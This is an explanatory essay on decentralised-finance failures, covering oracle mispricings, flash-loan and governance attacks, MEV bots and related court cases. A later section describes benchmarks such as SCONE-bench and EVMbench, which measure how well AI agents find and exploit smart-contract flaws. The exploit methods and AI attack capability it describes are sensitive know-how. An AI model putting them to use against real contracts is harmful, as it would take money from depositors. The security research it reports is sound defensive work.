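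Liquidation bots reacted within the same block, the batch of transactions that a blockchain processes together. They could take a whole cbETH by repaying about a dollar of debt, and they took 1,096, worth some $2.4 million. A smaller group of users put up a little collateral and borrowed cbETH at the false price. Moonwell's risk manager noticed the problem within four minutes and cut the borrowing limit to almost nothing, but this did not stop the liquidations. Correcting the oracle required a vote and a time lock that together took five days. Compound had faced a similar delay in 2021.

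Moonwell ended up with $1.78 million in loans that nobody was likely to repay. MEXC's *Moonwell Proposes $2.68M Recovery Plan After cbETH Liquidation Incident Harms 181 Borrowers* (2026) put the borrowers' losses at $2.68 million, of which Moonwell proposed to repay about $310,000 at once and the rest from future income over a year. The two figures may overlap, because a borrower whose collateral disappeared still had the borrowed money, and that unpaid loan is part of the $1.78 million.

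The code change listed Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author, so many people described the incident as a failure of AI-written code. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell*, an automatically written entry in a public monitor, classed it as an AI incident on the grounds that AI-assisted coding had contributed.

The published evidence that Claude wrote the faulty formula is thin. The edits by Claude that Rekt lists are small repairs, such as removing an unused import and correcting a test for negative prices. They don't include the formula, though Rekt still concludes that the AI made the error. The list does support the claim that Claude worked on the change without flagging the omission. GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, reviewed all four changed files and also missed it, as did the human reviewers. The vote to adopt the update passed with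 99.1% in favor.

Pashov, the security auditor who had drawn attention to Claude's part, soon accepted that a senior developer could have made the same mistake and criticised the project's testing instead, according to Web3 is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. The developer Mikko Ohtamaa also pointed out that none of Moonwell's tests checked whether a price was plausible.

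Patrick Collins of the security firm Cyfrin made the better argument for blaming AI when he said that it is very good at convincing people their code is good. That might help explain why so many reviewers let the change through. But Compound's reviewers and voters also let a simple error through in 2021, before Claude was released. A test that blocked the launch of an oracle quoting cbETH at $1.12 would have stopped the mistake whether a person or an AI had made it.

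Moonwell also had a recent reason to write such a test. In November 2025, an oracle it used priced one unit of a different token, wrsETH, at about 1.65 million ether, or $5.8 billion. Someone exploited the error within 30 seconds, and Moonwell was left with almost $3.7 million of bad debt (Web3 is Going Just Great, *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*, 2025).

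### Compound and the $1.30 dollar

Compound's trouble in November 2020 began with a price from real trades. On 26 November bitcoin and ether fell by more than 10%, and traders rushed into stablecoins, tokens such as Dai that are designed to hold a steady value. Dai briefly rose from its usual $1 to $1.30 on the exchange Coinbase Pro. Compound took its prices from that exchange, so it calculated that everyone who had borrowed Dai owed 30% more.

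*An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (2021) attributed a jump in Compound's liquidations in November 2020 to an irregular Dai price from the oracle. The Block's *DAI price increase led to a massive $88 million worth of liquidations* (2020) counted $88.4 million in liquidated collateral, while the 2021 study found $807 million of liquidations in the entire history of four leading lenders up to April 2021. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said that 124 users were affected. The biggest of the November liquidations took about $50 million from an account that had apparently been collecting Compound's rewards. Lehar and Parlour found no larger liquidation among more than 38,000 over four years.

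Compound's sanity bound allowed Coinbase's price only if it was within 20% of a time-weighted average price from Uniswap, a DeFi exchange, according to Mason's *Mass Liquidations On Compound Have Turned Attention To Chainlink As Critical Tool*. If that average had stayed at $1.00, the contract would have rejected any price above $1.20. But Dai's price also spiked on Uniswap, and once the average passed about $1.08, a price of $1.30 was within the limit.

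People disagreed about whether the check had worked. Hayden Adams, the founder of Uniswap, argued that it had rejected the most extreme prices and prevented a much worse outcome. Critics replied that Compound should have drawn on more exchanges. Dai had stayed relatively stable on Kraken and Bitfinex, and lenders that used Chainlink, an oracle network that combines many sources, were unaffected. Both arguments seem sound. The check limited the error, but a 20% margin is wide for a coin that is supposed to cost a dollar. A very narrow margin would have caused trouble too, because stablecoins sometimes move away from their target price, as Dai had done in March.

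*Systemic Fragility in Decentralized Markets*, the economist Zhiguo He's discussion of Lehar and Parlour's paper, leaves open whether manipulation or the temporary fall in bitcoin caused the spike. In the crash of October 2025, similar price gaps opened between one exchange and the others for several tokens.

In September 2021, Compound's voters approved a plan to refund the borrowers' 8% liquidation penalty, about 6.8 million Dai in all, by 1.68 million votes to 103,000. The proposal, Tally's *Distribute DAI to Users Affected in the DAI Liquidations* (2021), fairly called the price rise "unexpected". The price was real, but the contract should not have relied on it alone.

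### Prices that somebody moved or forged

In October 2022 a trader named Avraham Eisenberg deliberately inflated a price used by Mango Markets, a DeFi exchange that also made loans. He first built up a large position whose value depended on MNGO, Mango's own thinly traded token. He then bought MNGO on the outside exchanges that supplied prices to Mango's oracle, and its price rose more than tenfold in about half an hour. Mango's contracts valued his position at the new price and let him withdraw about $110 million of other customers' assets as loans. When MNGO fell back, his collateral no longer covered the loans. The oracle had reported MNGO's trading price accurately, but the contracts wrongly valued a huge position as if anyone could sell it all at that price.

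Eisenberg's lawyers told a New York jury in April 2024 that he had used a "successful, legal trading strategy" that Mango allowed, according to Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial*. The jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian vacated the two commodities convictions, which left prosecutors free to consider a new trial, and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025).

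Much of the ruling was about location, because prosecutors had to show that an essential part of the crime took place in their district. They pointed to staff in Manhattan who had helped identify the manipulation, and to an investor in Poughkeepsie who had tried and failed to withdraw MNGO. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that the judge counted neither as part of what Eisenberg had done. On wire fraud, the judge also found no material misrepresentation because, in his view, the evidence did not show that Eisenberg had told Mango anything false.

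The ruling doesn't make this kind of trading legal. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the defence "the platform allowed it" worked only for what Eisenberg did on Mango itself. The court judged his purchases on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market, where Mango's rules were irrelevant. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reported that prosecutors appealed against the wire fraud acquittal early in 2026, arguing that the judge had ignored critical evidence. The appeal appears to be undecided.

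Attackers have continued to use this method since the case. In August 2026 Moonwell lost about $8.7 million, almost five times its February loss, when an attacker raised the price of MAMO, a thinly traded collateral token, and borrowed a bitcoin-backed token against it. Moonwell responded by cutting its borrowing limits to practically zero, according to The Block's *Moonwell investigates lending market issue on Base* (2026). Using a price averaged over several hours would make such an attack more expensive. Limiting how much anyone can borrow against a thinly traded token is probably more dependable, since it reduces the loss even if the oracle reports a false price.

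An attacker who can forge an oracle's message can set any price without spending the money it takes to move a market. This happened to Hydration, a DeFi blockchain, in an attack reported on 3 December 2026. The crypto critic Molly White wrote in *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* that the attacker forged a price update from Wormhole, a service that carries data between blockchains, which made Hydration value a small amount of collateral at billions of dollars. The attacker borrowed against it and took about 1,421 ether. Hydration paused its network and offered the attacker a tenth of the money to return the rest.

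In July the trading platform Ostium had lost $23.75 million in a similar way. SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026) reported that an attacker broke into the systems that supplied its prices, passed off false reports as valid ones, and quickly opened and closed large positions at a fake profit. Collecting prices from more exchanges does not stop an attacker who can forge the report delivered to the contract. The receiving contract can still help by rejecting implausible prices, and such a check should easily catch collateral whose value suddenly jumps to billions.

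### The Associated Press tweet of 23 April 2013

News is harder to check than a price. Prices from several sources can be averaged, but the first report of an event, real or fake, often comes from only one. At 1:07 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) to announce that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. Between 1:08 and 1:10 the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by about 143 points, or 1%. The companies in the S&P 500 index briefly lost some $136 billion in market value. The AP and the White House quickly denied the story, and prices recovered within minutes. A group of hackers who supported the Syrian government claimed responsibility. Their motive seems to have been political, but anyone who knew about the tweet in advance could have made a large profit.

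Many people blamed programs that scan headlines for words such as "explosion" and sell before a person could finish reading. Such programs existed, and some trading firms were already paying for machine-readable news. But the timing is ambiguous. A program reading Twitter directly could have sold in well under a second, while the fall lasted about two minutes, long enough for people to see the tweet and sell in a panic. Market makers' software may also have withdrawn its bids as the price began to move, which would have let fairly modest selling push the price down a lot.

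Order records that identify each trader could distinguish between these explanations, but exchanges don't publish them, and no regulator appears to have released an account of who sold first. Automated readers could plausibly have started the fall, and automated trading of some kind probably deepened it, but nobody has shown how much of the 1% drop was due to either.

An agent can protect itself by waiting for a second news outlet to confirm a report, but it will then act late when the report is true. A firm that makes money by trading first will be reluctant to wait. A language model might instead judge whether a story is believable, and researchers have begun to test how such models trade on fake headlines. But this would protect only agents that trade on the news itself. Once the first sellers had acted on the AP tweet, share prices really did fall, so a program that sold when the market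 dropped would have sold too, even if it never read headlines.

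## Exploits that finish before a person can respond

When an oracle overvalued a token on Moonwell in November 2025, someone exploited the error within 30 seconds. Nobody at Moonwell could have understood the fault in that time, let alone corrected it. But some attackers have prepared their thefts in public for days, and one had to wait weeks before spending the money. Working out a time budget helps to judge whether an exploit was too fast to stop.

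Let d be the time defenders need to detect an exploit, c the time they need to choose a response, and a the time they need to carry it out. Let h be the time from the first loss to the last. Defenders can save some of the money only if

d + c + a < h.

If the money leaves at a steady rate, the share responders can save is 1 − (d + c + a) ÷ h, where d + c + a is their total response time and h is the time it takes for all the money to leave. At machine speed, h is too short for even the most alert person to respond.

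Knight Capital's failure lasted 45 minutes, which was long enough for staff to respond. If they had switched off the router within five minutes, they would have avoided about 89% of the loss. Stock markets also allow some time for correction after a trade, since American share trades now settle one business day later.

Ethereum adds a block of transactions every twelve seconds, so a transaction that arrives at a random moment and gets into the next block waits about six seconds on average. That is enough time for a program to examine it and react, but not for a person. A theft spread evenly over 100 blocks lasts 20 minutes, so defenders who need five minutes to respond can still save three quarters of the money.

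An atomic transaction leaves effectively no time to respond while it runs, so defenders have to prevent the theft, get their own transaction in ahead of it, or recover the money later.

### Borrowing a billion dollars for one transaction

To take over an ordinary company by buying its shares, a buyer must raise the money, hold the shares for a while and risk a fall in their price. A flash loan removes all three obstacles if the takeover fits into one transaction. If the attempt fails, the borrower loses little more than a transaction fee.

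Beanstalk, a DeFi project whose Bean token was meant to stay worth one dollar, was vulnerable to this kind of takeover. Users who deposited assets received votes on changes to its code. Holders of two thirds of the votes could put a change into effect immediately if it had been proposed at least 24 hours earlier. On 17 April 2022, at about 12:24 UTC, an attacker used a flash loan of about $1 billion to acquire more than two thirds of the votes, passed a proposal that handed over the project's assets, and repaid the loan. The repayments listed in CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* imply a fee of 0.09%, or about $900,000.

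The Verge's *Beanstalk founders dismissed concerns about governance attacks before losing $182 million* reports that the takeover took less than 13 seconds, roughly the time Ethereum then took to add a block. Even that overstates the duration, because the loan, vote and withdrawal were all parts of one atomic transaction. Someone able to react within a second still could not have intervened between those steps.

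Reports put the loss at either $182 million or about $77 million. The larger figure includes Beans, which lost most of their value after the attack. The smaller figure, from Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), counts only the other assets users had deposited and is closer to what the attacker gained. About three hours after the theft, the attacker began moving the money into Tornado Cash, a service that hides where funds came from. Beanstalk offered to let the attacker keep a tenth of the money in exchange for the rest (Morris, *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto*, 2022), but the attacker did not return it. The project relaunched in August.

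The Beanstalk Farms theft was an extreme case of a common method. TechTarget's *Cryptocurrency theft leaves Beanstalk Farms future in doubt* cited a CertiK count of 17 flash-loan attacks on DeFi platforms in 2022 by then, none nearly as costly.

Euler, a DeFi lender, lost about $197 million to flash-loan attacks on 13 March 2023. As at Knight, the cause was a missing check. A function added the previous year let users give up some of their collateral without testing whether the rest still covered their loans. An attacker with little money could have exploited this only on a small scale, but flash loans made it possible to empty most of the platform within minutes.

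Euler's depositors nevertheless recovered nearly all of the $197 million, which the attacker returned within about three weeks. The company had messaged the attacker over the blockchain, offered a share of the money for its return and then offered a reward for information. The theft took minutes, but spending stolen money is slow because anyone can follow it on a public ledger and exchanges may freeze it. Beanstalk made a similar offer and got nothing back, so Euler's recovery partly depended on who the attacker was.

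### Bots that copy what they see

An attacker's transaction may be visible to others before it takes effect, and so may a rescuer's. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) explains that computers in the Ethereum network pass new transactions to their neighbors, and any of them can simulate a waiting transaction to see what it would do. A bot that finds a profitable trade in the queue can submit a copy with a higher fee. Whoever assembles the next block usually gives priority to the highest fees, so the copy takes effect first and the original fails.

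The study describes one such contest on 15 November 2018. A trader had offered to buy an obscure token at ten times its market rate, probably because of a typing error. Two bots sent a total of 85 bids for the right to fill the order. The winning bid came 4.94 seconds after the first and offered more than five times its fee rate. The winner made about $260 after paying a fee of about $5, and the loser still paid a smaller fee.

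Daian and colleagues collected public messages from people who said they had made such mistakes and begged the bots' owners to return their money. The bots themselves could not read these appeals. One man wrote that he had put in the savings of a whole village, but the researchers could not verify his account or the others.

The researchers had already warned of the problem in August 2017 and had run their own bot to prove it was real. The bot won 58% of the opportunities it tried for, but rivals soon outcompeted it. Most of the bots that were profitable by 2019 had started shortly after the warning. By that year, the researchers could identify at least $6 million in total profit, mostly from harmless-looking trades between exchanges. They called the wider category "miner extractable value" (MEV), the profit available to whoever chooses and orders the transactions in a block.

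A bot can copy a profitable transaction without being programmed to recognise what it does. Paradigm's *Ethereum is a Dark Forest* (2020), by Dan Robinson and Georgios Konstantopoulos, describes a failed attempt to evade such bots. Someone had accidentally sent about $12,000 of tokens to a contract from which anyone could withdraw them, and had asked for help in an online forum. Nobody had taken the tokens in about eight hours. Robinson realised he could withdraw them for their owner, but he knew that some bots simulate every queued transaction and resubmit any profitable one with their own address in place of the sender's.

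He and several engineers therefore disguised the rescue by splitting it into two transactions that would reveal nothing unless both ran. They meant to get both into the same block, but after several technical problems they grew careless, and the second went into a later block. A bot took the tokens within seconds of that transaction reaching the queue.

So the money was fairly safe while people had to find the flaw themselves, but it was lost almost as soon as a working withdrawal was publicly visible. Repairing or emptying a faulty contract in public is therefore dangerous, because any bot can use what the rescue reveals to steal the money.

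People can copy exploits too. On 1 August 2022, somebody found that Nomad, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, was accepting withdrawals without valid proof of a deposit. A routine update had introduced the fault several weeks earlier. The first successful theft was publicly visible, and others could repeat it by copying the transaction and substituting their own address. People using hundreds of addresses took about $190 million over a few hours, which was long enough for many of them to notice the thefts and decide to join in.

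Some of those who took money from Nomad said they were keeping it safe, and Nomad recovered over $30 million after offering to let people keep a tenth. So many people took money that there was no single attacker to negotiate with, unlike at Euler. Blocking the first thief after an hour would not have been enough, because others could still have copied the attack until the flaw was closed.

Because a copying bot doesn't distinguish a theft from an ordinary trade, it can also take money from a thief. During attacks on pools at the exchange Curve in July 2023, a bot operator called c0ffeebabe.eth got in ahead of an attacker and later returned about 2,900 ether, then worth over $5 million. A few months earlier, the security firm BlockSec had rescued a similar amount for the lender ParaSpace, using a system built for the purpose. A rescue can beat even an atomic theft because it takes effect first.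 But the bot has to detect the attack in advance, and an attacker can avoid the public queue by sending the transaction privately to the people assembling the block. The bot's owner can also decide to keep the money.

### When trading bots were the victims

Traders who lost money to copying bots had good reason to send transactions privately, and the bots' owners did so to hide from rivals. By 2023 most Ethereum validators, who had replaced miners in producing blocks, used software called MEV-Boost to receive complete blocks full of profitable trades from specialist builders. A go-between called a relay kept each block's contents secret until the validator had committed to it, so the validator could not take the trades for itself.

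Many of these trades were "sandwiches", in which a bot buys just before a customer and sells just after. In the pool from the introduction, with 1,000 tokens and $1,000,000, a customer who spends $100,000 receives about 91 tokens. If a bot spends $50,000 first, the customer gets only 83, and the bot can then sell at a profit of about $9,700 before fees. The bot makes money reliably as long as nobody changes the order of the trades.

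On 2 April 2023, a validator baited several sandwich bots with attractive trades, obtained their private orders through a flaw in a relay, and rearranged them for its own benefit. Prosecutors later put the gain at about $25 million in about twelve seconds, the time of a single block. *Post mortem* (2023), by Flashbots, which maintained the relay software, put it at about $20 million.

The response took much longer than twelve seconds:

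| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April, 11:29 p.m. | The attack begins | 0 |
| 3 April, 6:11 a.m. | First public description | 6 hours 42 minutes |
| 7:47 a.m. | The relay's operators switch it off | 8 hours 18 minutes |
| 10:06 a.m. | Developers release a repair | 10 hours 37 minutes |

The hurried repairs could not help the original victims. They stopped others from repeating the attack but also caused new problems. While investigating, the developers found another possible attack, in which a validator would request a block very late in its turn. They imposed a two-second cutoff, but honest validators began to miss their turns, so the developers extended it to three seconds the next day. Konstantopoulos and Neuder (2023) found that the five repairs, together with network delays and validators' behavior, briefly made Ethereum unstable on 6 April, when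 more blocks than usual dropped out of the chain after parts of the network had accepted them.

In May 2024, American prosecutors charged two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, with wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*, the brothers planned the operation for months, studied how their victims traded, and refused requests to return the money. The defense said the operation was a legitimate trading strategy.

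After a three-week trial, the jury deliberated for three days without agreeing on a verdict, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025, as reported in Bloomberg's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025). Prosecutors asked for a new trial as early as February. Instead, Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026, ruling that the evidence showed no material misrepresentation, which a wire fraud conviction requires.

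Clarke wrote that the brothers' scheme might have gone against the spirit of MEV-Boost's design but involved no false statement to the victims. She compared the case to that of Avraham Eisenberg, whose wire fraud conviction over Mango Markets another judge had overturned for a similar reason. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) quotes her description of Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". The brothers had no terms to break, whereas in *Quoine v B2C2* a sentence in the exchange's terms decided who could keep the money.

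Clarke also rejected the prosecution's theory that the brothers had passed themselves off as honest validators. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, which campaigns for cryptocurrency users, had worried that this theory would let the government impose its own code of conduct on validators. His worry was reasonable, because software has many unwritten conventions and validators could hardly know which ones it would be a crime to break. But the ruling means that owners of trading bots can expect little help from fraud law when somebody tricks their bots without saying anything false.

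The ruling leaves other kinds of liability open. Clarke said she was not deciding whether the conduct was right or moral, or whether it violated laws that prosecutors had not used, according to *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The acquittal on these charges is probably final, however, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977) that prosecutors cannot appeal when a judge acquits defendants after their jury has deadlocked. Prosecutors could appeal in Eisenberg's case because his jury had convicted him.

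### Is speed the real problem?

A defender who watches only for the theft may miss a much longer warning period before it. Beanstalk's attacker had to propose the change to the protocol's code before voting on it. The proposal was public for a little over 24 hours, which was more than enough time for a person to read the code, raise the alarm and disable voting.

At a public meeting on the evening of the attack, Beanstalk's three founders said they had seen two proposals that appeared on the blockchain the day before, according to notes Beanstalk published. These were the first proposals that the development team had not known about in advance. One seemed to donate $250,000 in Beans to Ukraine, and the founders took the other for an accidental duplicate. They found this strange but "didn't think much of it". The attacker did send $250,000 to a Ukrainian donation fund after the theft, according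 to CertiK.

The founders had also received more general warnings. In February a user wrote in Beanstalk's chat that the rules did not seem to account for flash-loan attacks on its voting system. The founders' account replied that manipulation was "not a concern in any capacity" until people could trade the voting token. Five days before the attack, someone asked at a public session why Beanstalk was not vulnerable to flash loans. The Verge found that the answer covered only price manipulation.

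The founders' failure to stop the theft is understandable, because a suspicious proposal with almost no votes looks harmless and the flash loan hid the attacker's voting power until the last moment. In the week before the attack, users had moved far more of Beanstalk's assets into trading pools, where a borrower could acquire enough of them to control the vote. A rule that had been fairly safe when few such assets were available became dangerous, even though nobody had changed it.

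Still, more speed would not have helped much. The founders paused the contract and removed the voting system after the attack, so they could presumably have done so the day before if they had understood the danger. A better voting rule would have helped even if nobody had understood the danger. If Beanstalk had counted only votes that people held before a proposal appeared, a loan taken out on the day of the vote would have given the attacker no influence. Alternatively, a time lock between the vote and its effect would have given users time to object once the attacker's majority was visible.

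The best-known case of a delay saving stolen money is the 2016 attack on The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum. The fund had raised ether worth about $150 million. On 17 June an attacker began withdrawing the same balance repeatedly, which was possible because the contract paid out before updating its records. Developers had publicly discussed this type of flaw in the days before. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million.

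But The DAO's rules sent withdrawn money to a new fund, where it had to stay for about four weeks. The designers had not meant the delay as protection against theft. While the attacker waited, a group of volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether out of reach, and Ethereum's users argued about what to do with the rest. On 20 July most of them adopted a software update that moved the ether to a contract where investors could reclaim it.

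For The DAO, h was about a month if it includes the time before the attacker could spend the money, and the community took nearly all of that time to respond. Detecting the theft took hours. Deciding on a response was much harder, because reversing a contract's outcome broke the promise that nobody could. A minority rejected the reversal and kept using the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the theft still stands. A delay is therefore useful only if somebody has the authority to act during it, and many DeFi users joined because they did not want anyone to have that authority.

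Balancer faced the same conflict on 3 November 2025, when an attacker stole over $120 million from its trading pools on several blockchains. The attacker exploited a rounding flaw by making many tiny errors add up. Automated monitors sent alerts early in the attack, and Balancer paused the pools it could. It could not pause many of the older ones, because their designers had made the power to pause them expire after a set period so that users would not have to trust Balancer indefinitely.

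Others had kept more control over their systems. The validators of Berachain, one of the affected blockchains, halted the entire network, and a bot operator who had ended up with about $12.8 million taken there returned it. StakeWise, which issued one of the stolen tokens, used its emergency powers to recover about $19 million more. These interventions worked, but a dishonest operator could use the same powers to seize customers' assets, and halting Berachain stopped everyone else's transactions too.

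Defenders had years to find Balancer's flaw before the attack, and several security firms audited the code in that time. Euler's flawed code had been in use for about eight months. In both cases an attacker found what the auditors had missed. AI systems that search code for flaws could help both attackers and defenders find them sooner.

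## AI systems that find exploitable flaws in financial code

Searching a contract for flaws used to take so much skilled work that attackers mostly targeted contracts holding a lot of money. With large language models, the search takes far less skilled work. A model with access to software tools can read a contract, guess where the flaws are and test the guess on a private copy of the blockchain. Researchers have measured this ability by letting models steal simulated money.

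### SCONE-bench

In December 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a project of Anthropic and the research training programme MATS. It contains 405 smart contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each one, the test recreates the blockchain on an isolated computer and gives an AI agent the contract's code, one hour, and a million units of the blockchain's own currency. The agent succeeds if it ends with at least 0.1 units more than it started with.

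Ten models had eight tries at each contract. Between them they exploited 207, or 51%, for a simulated $550.1 million. But many of these attacks were described online before the models were trained, so the models might have remembered them. The researchers looked separately at 34 contracts attacked after the models' training data ended, which was March 2025 for most models and June for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together reproduced 19 of these attacks, worth up to $4.6 million. A year earlier, the best result on such contracts was 2%, worth about $5,000.

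The researchers also checked whether agents could find flaws that nobody had reported. They started with 9.4 million contracts added to one blockchain over six months and kept the 2,849 that were actively traded tokens with published code and at least $1,000 of liquidity. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both found two unknown flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation. GPT-5's scan cost $3,476, which left a profit of $218.

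Such a search pays if

q × v > c,

where q is the share of contracts with a flaw the agent can exploit, v is the average amount taken from each, and c is the cost of scanning one contract. Here q × v was 2 ÷ 2,849 × $1,847, or about $1.30, and c was $1.22. That margin would not cover anyone's salary. But the number of tokens (the units of text that models are billed for) needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude models. If the cost of a scan fell as much, an attacker would break even at about $520 per flaw instead of $1,738.

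### What a simulated dollar is worth

These simulations are fairly realistic in one respect, since they use copies of real contracts and their balances, and a real attacker would also rehearse on a private copy. The two flaws the agents found among the 2,849 contracts were also real. Somebody exploited one four days after the agents found it and took about $1,000. While the researchers were still arranging a rescue for the other contract, an anonymous rescuer emptied it and returned the money to its owners. So other people, who may or may not have used AI, found both flaws at about the same time.

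But in the simulation, no rival bot copies the agent's transaction, no operator pauses the contract and no exchange freezes the proceeds. The agent also starts with a million ether, worth more than a billion dollars, though a real attacker could borrow some of that through flash loans. And the benchmark includes only contracts known to be exploitable, so a success rate of 51% is a poor guide to an agent's chances with a contract picked at random. In the scan of new contracts, the agents succeeded with about one in 1,400.

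The totals also depend heavily on a few rich contracts. Two of the 19 reproduced attacks account for 92% of the $4.6 million, and the other 17 averaged about $22,000. Xiao and colleagues calculated that the amount the models took had doubled every 1.3 months over the previous year, but one more success on a rich contract could change that figure a lot. They found no meaningful link between the complexity of a contract's code and the money lost, which depended mainly on how much the contract held. Dollar totals still show differences between successful attacks that a success rate would miss. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by looking for the same flaw elsewhere.

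Xiao and colleagues concluded that current agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025 on their own. That conclusion is too broad because they excluded attacks that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people.

### Newer tests and newer models

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (February 2026) presented another benchmark, developed with the crypto investment firm Paradigm. It uses 117 serious flaws from 40 security audits to test whether agents can find flaws, repair them without breaking the contract, and exploit them. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on exploiting, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which was about six months older. The best scores at launch were lower for the other two skills, at 45.6% for finding flaws and 41.5% for repairing them, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. OpenAI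 noted that agents looking for flaws sometimes stop after the first one, whereas an agent told to take the money has a clear goal and keeps trying.

The benchmark has weaknesses. OpenZeppelin (2026) found that nobody could exploit at least four of the flaws the benchmark labels "high severity" in practice, so a model could earn points for a false alarm. Most of the audits were also public before the models' training ended.

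*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) avoided that problem by using 22 real attacks that took place after every model it tested had been released. The best agent identified the flaw in 65% of the cases it completed. But when five agents had up to six hours to exploit each of the 22 contracts, all 110 attempts failed. The researchers concluded that agents are useful for a first check but cannot replace human auditors. That conclusion suits BlockSec, the security firm where Zhou works and Peng was an intern, but the complete lack of successful exploits is still striking.

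Peng and colleagues' result soon looked out of date. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had exploited all 12 contracts in an updated SCONE-bench, for a simulated $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million. The real attacks on these contracts, too, were reported after the models' training data ended. Better models don't fully explain the difference from Peng and colleagues' result, because weaker models also exploited some of the 12. Anthropic's models had eight tries at each contract, and the two studies used different contracts. The total again depends on a few big targets, such as Truebit, which lost $26 million in the real attack.

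For models released since the summer, the closest evidence comes from general hacking tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the OpenAI model released in September on real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither model solved any in the top category. The tests did not cover smart contracts, but attacking those takes much of the same skill, so the scores from early 2026 probably understate how well current models can exploit DeFi code.

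### Does cheap search favor attackers?

Many security specialists think AI is shifting the advantage in DeFi to attackers. In DL News' *Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars*, Gerrit Hall, co-founder of the security company Firepan, said that everyone should stop using DeFi for now. The argument is that searching for flaws now takes little effort, that anyone can read deployed code, which its owners often cannot change, and that defenders have to find every flaw while an attacker needs only one. People who sell security have an interest in making this argument, but it deserves an answer.

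Cheap search helps defenders as well. An attacker has to pay for thousands of fruitless scans, while a developer needs to scan only one contract and can do so before it holds any money. The developer also knows what the code is supposed to do, which seems to matter a lot. Peng and colleagues report that in EVMbench's own experiments, hints from people raised one agent's exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7%. Another model repaired 90.2% of flaws once it was told which mechanism was broken. However, Gabi Urrutia of the security firm Halborn argues that attackers can profit from thefts too small to justify the same effort by defenders. His argument is most convincing for abandoned contracts, where nobody is left to pay for a scan. Xiao and colleagues could not reach the developers of either flawed contract they found.

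An attacker needs only one flaw that the developer missed, and the chance of finding one depends on how often their scans miss the same flaws. Suppose a scan finds any given flaw 65% of the time. If misses were independent, an attacker who ran the same scan after the developer would have a 65% chance of finding a given flaw the developer had missed. If both scans always missed the same flaws, the chance would be zero. The real figure lies between these, but Peng and colleagues' results suggest considerable overlap. All or nearly all of the agents found the flaw in six of the 22 contracts, and none found it in four others. A developer who uses the best available model can therefore remove many of the flaws that an attacker with the same model would find.

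Attackers can return with a better model than the one a developer used to test a contract. Mythos Preview was the only model in Anthropic's test that could exploit a contract belonging to Makina, so a developer who tested the contract with any of the others would have found no exploit. Urrutia sensibly concludes that one audit is no longer enough and projects need to keep scanning. Early access also matters. Anthropic initially restricted access to Mythos Preview, but Cheng and colleagues expected models of that level to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

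Public code also lets rescuers search for flaws, as the anonymous one did. Developers can build in a power to pause or upgrade a contract, though the power to pause had expired for many of Balancer's pools. But anyone who steals the key to an upgradeable contract can change it too. In April 2026, an attacker used a compromised administrator's key to install a malicious upgrade at Wasabi Protocol and took about $5 million, according to Halborn's *Month in Review Top DeFi Hacks of April 2026* (2026). A time lock would help users spot such a change, but it would also delay urgent fixes, as happened at Compound in 2021.

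### How thieves took the money in 2026

An agent that finds flaws in code cannot directly account for thefts that didn't involve any. Rivas (2026), in *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*, gives the security firm CertiK's figures for that month:

| Type of incident | Number | Loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet compromise | 11 | $207.6 million | $18.9 million |
| Private key compromise | 6 | $22.1 million | $3.7 million |
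| Exploit | 34 | $21.5 million | $0.6 million |
| Other | 12 | $17.0 million | $1.4 million |
| Total | 63 | $268.2 million | $4.3 million |

More than half of the incidents were exploits, but they caused only 8% of the losses. One case accounts for $133 million of the losses from wallet compromises. It was a series of unauthorised transfers from a bank account belonging to the French group Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, which seems odd to include in statistics on crypto wallets. Without it, the share of losses caused by exploits rises to 16%, still below the 55% caused by wallet compromises.

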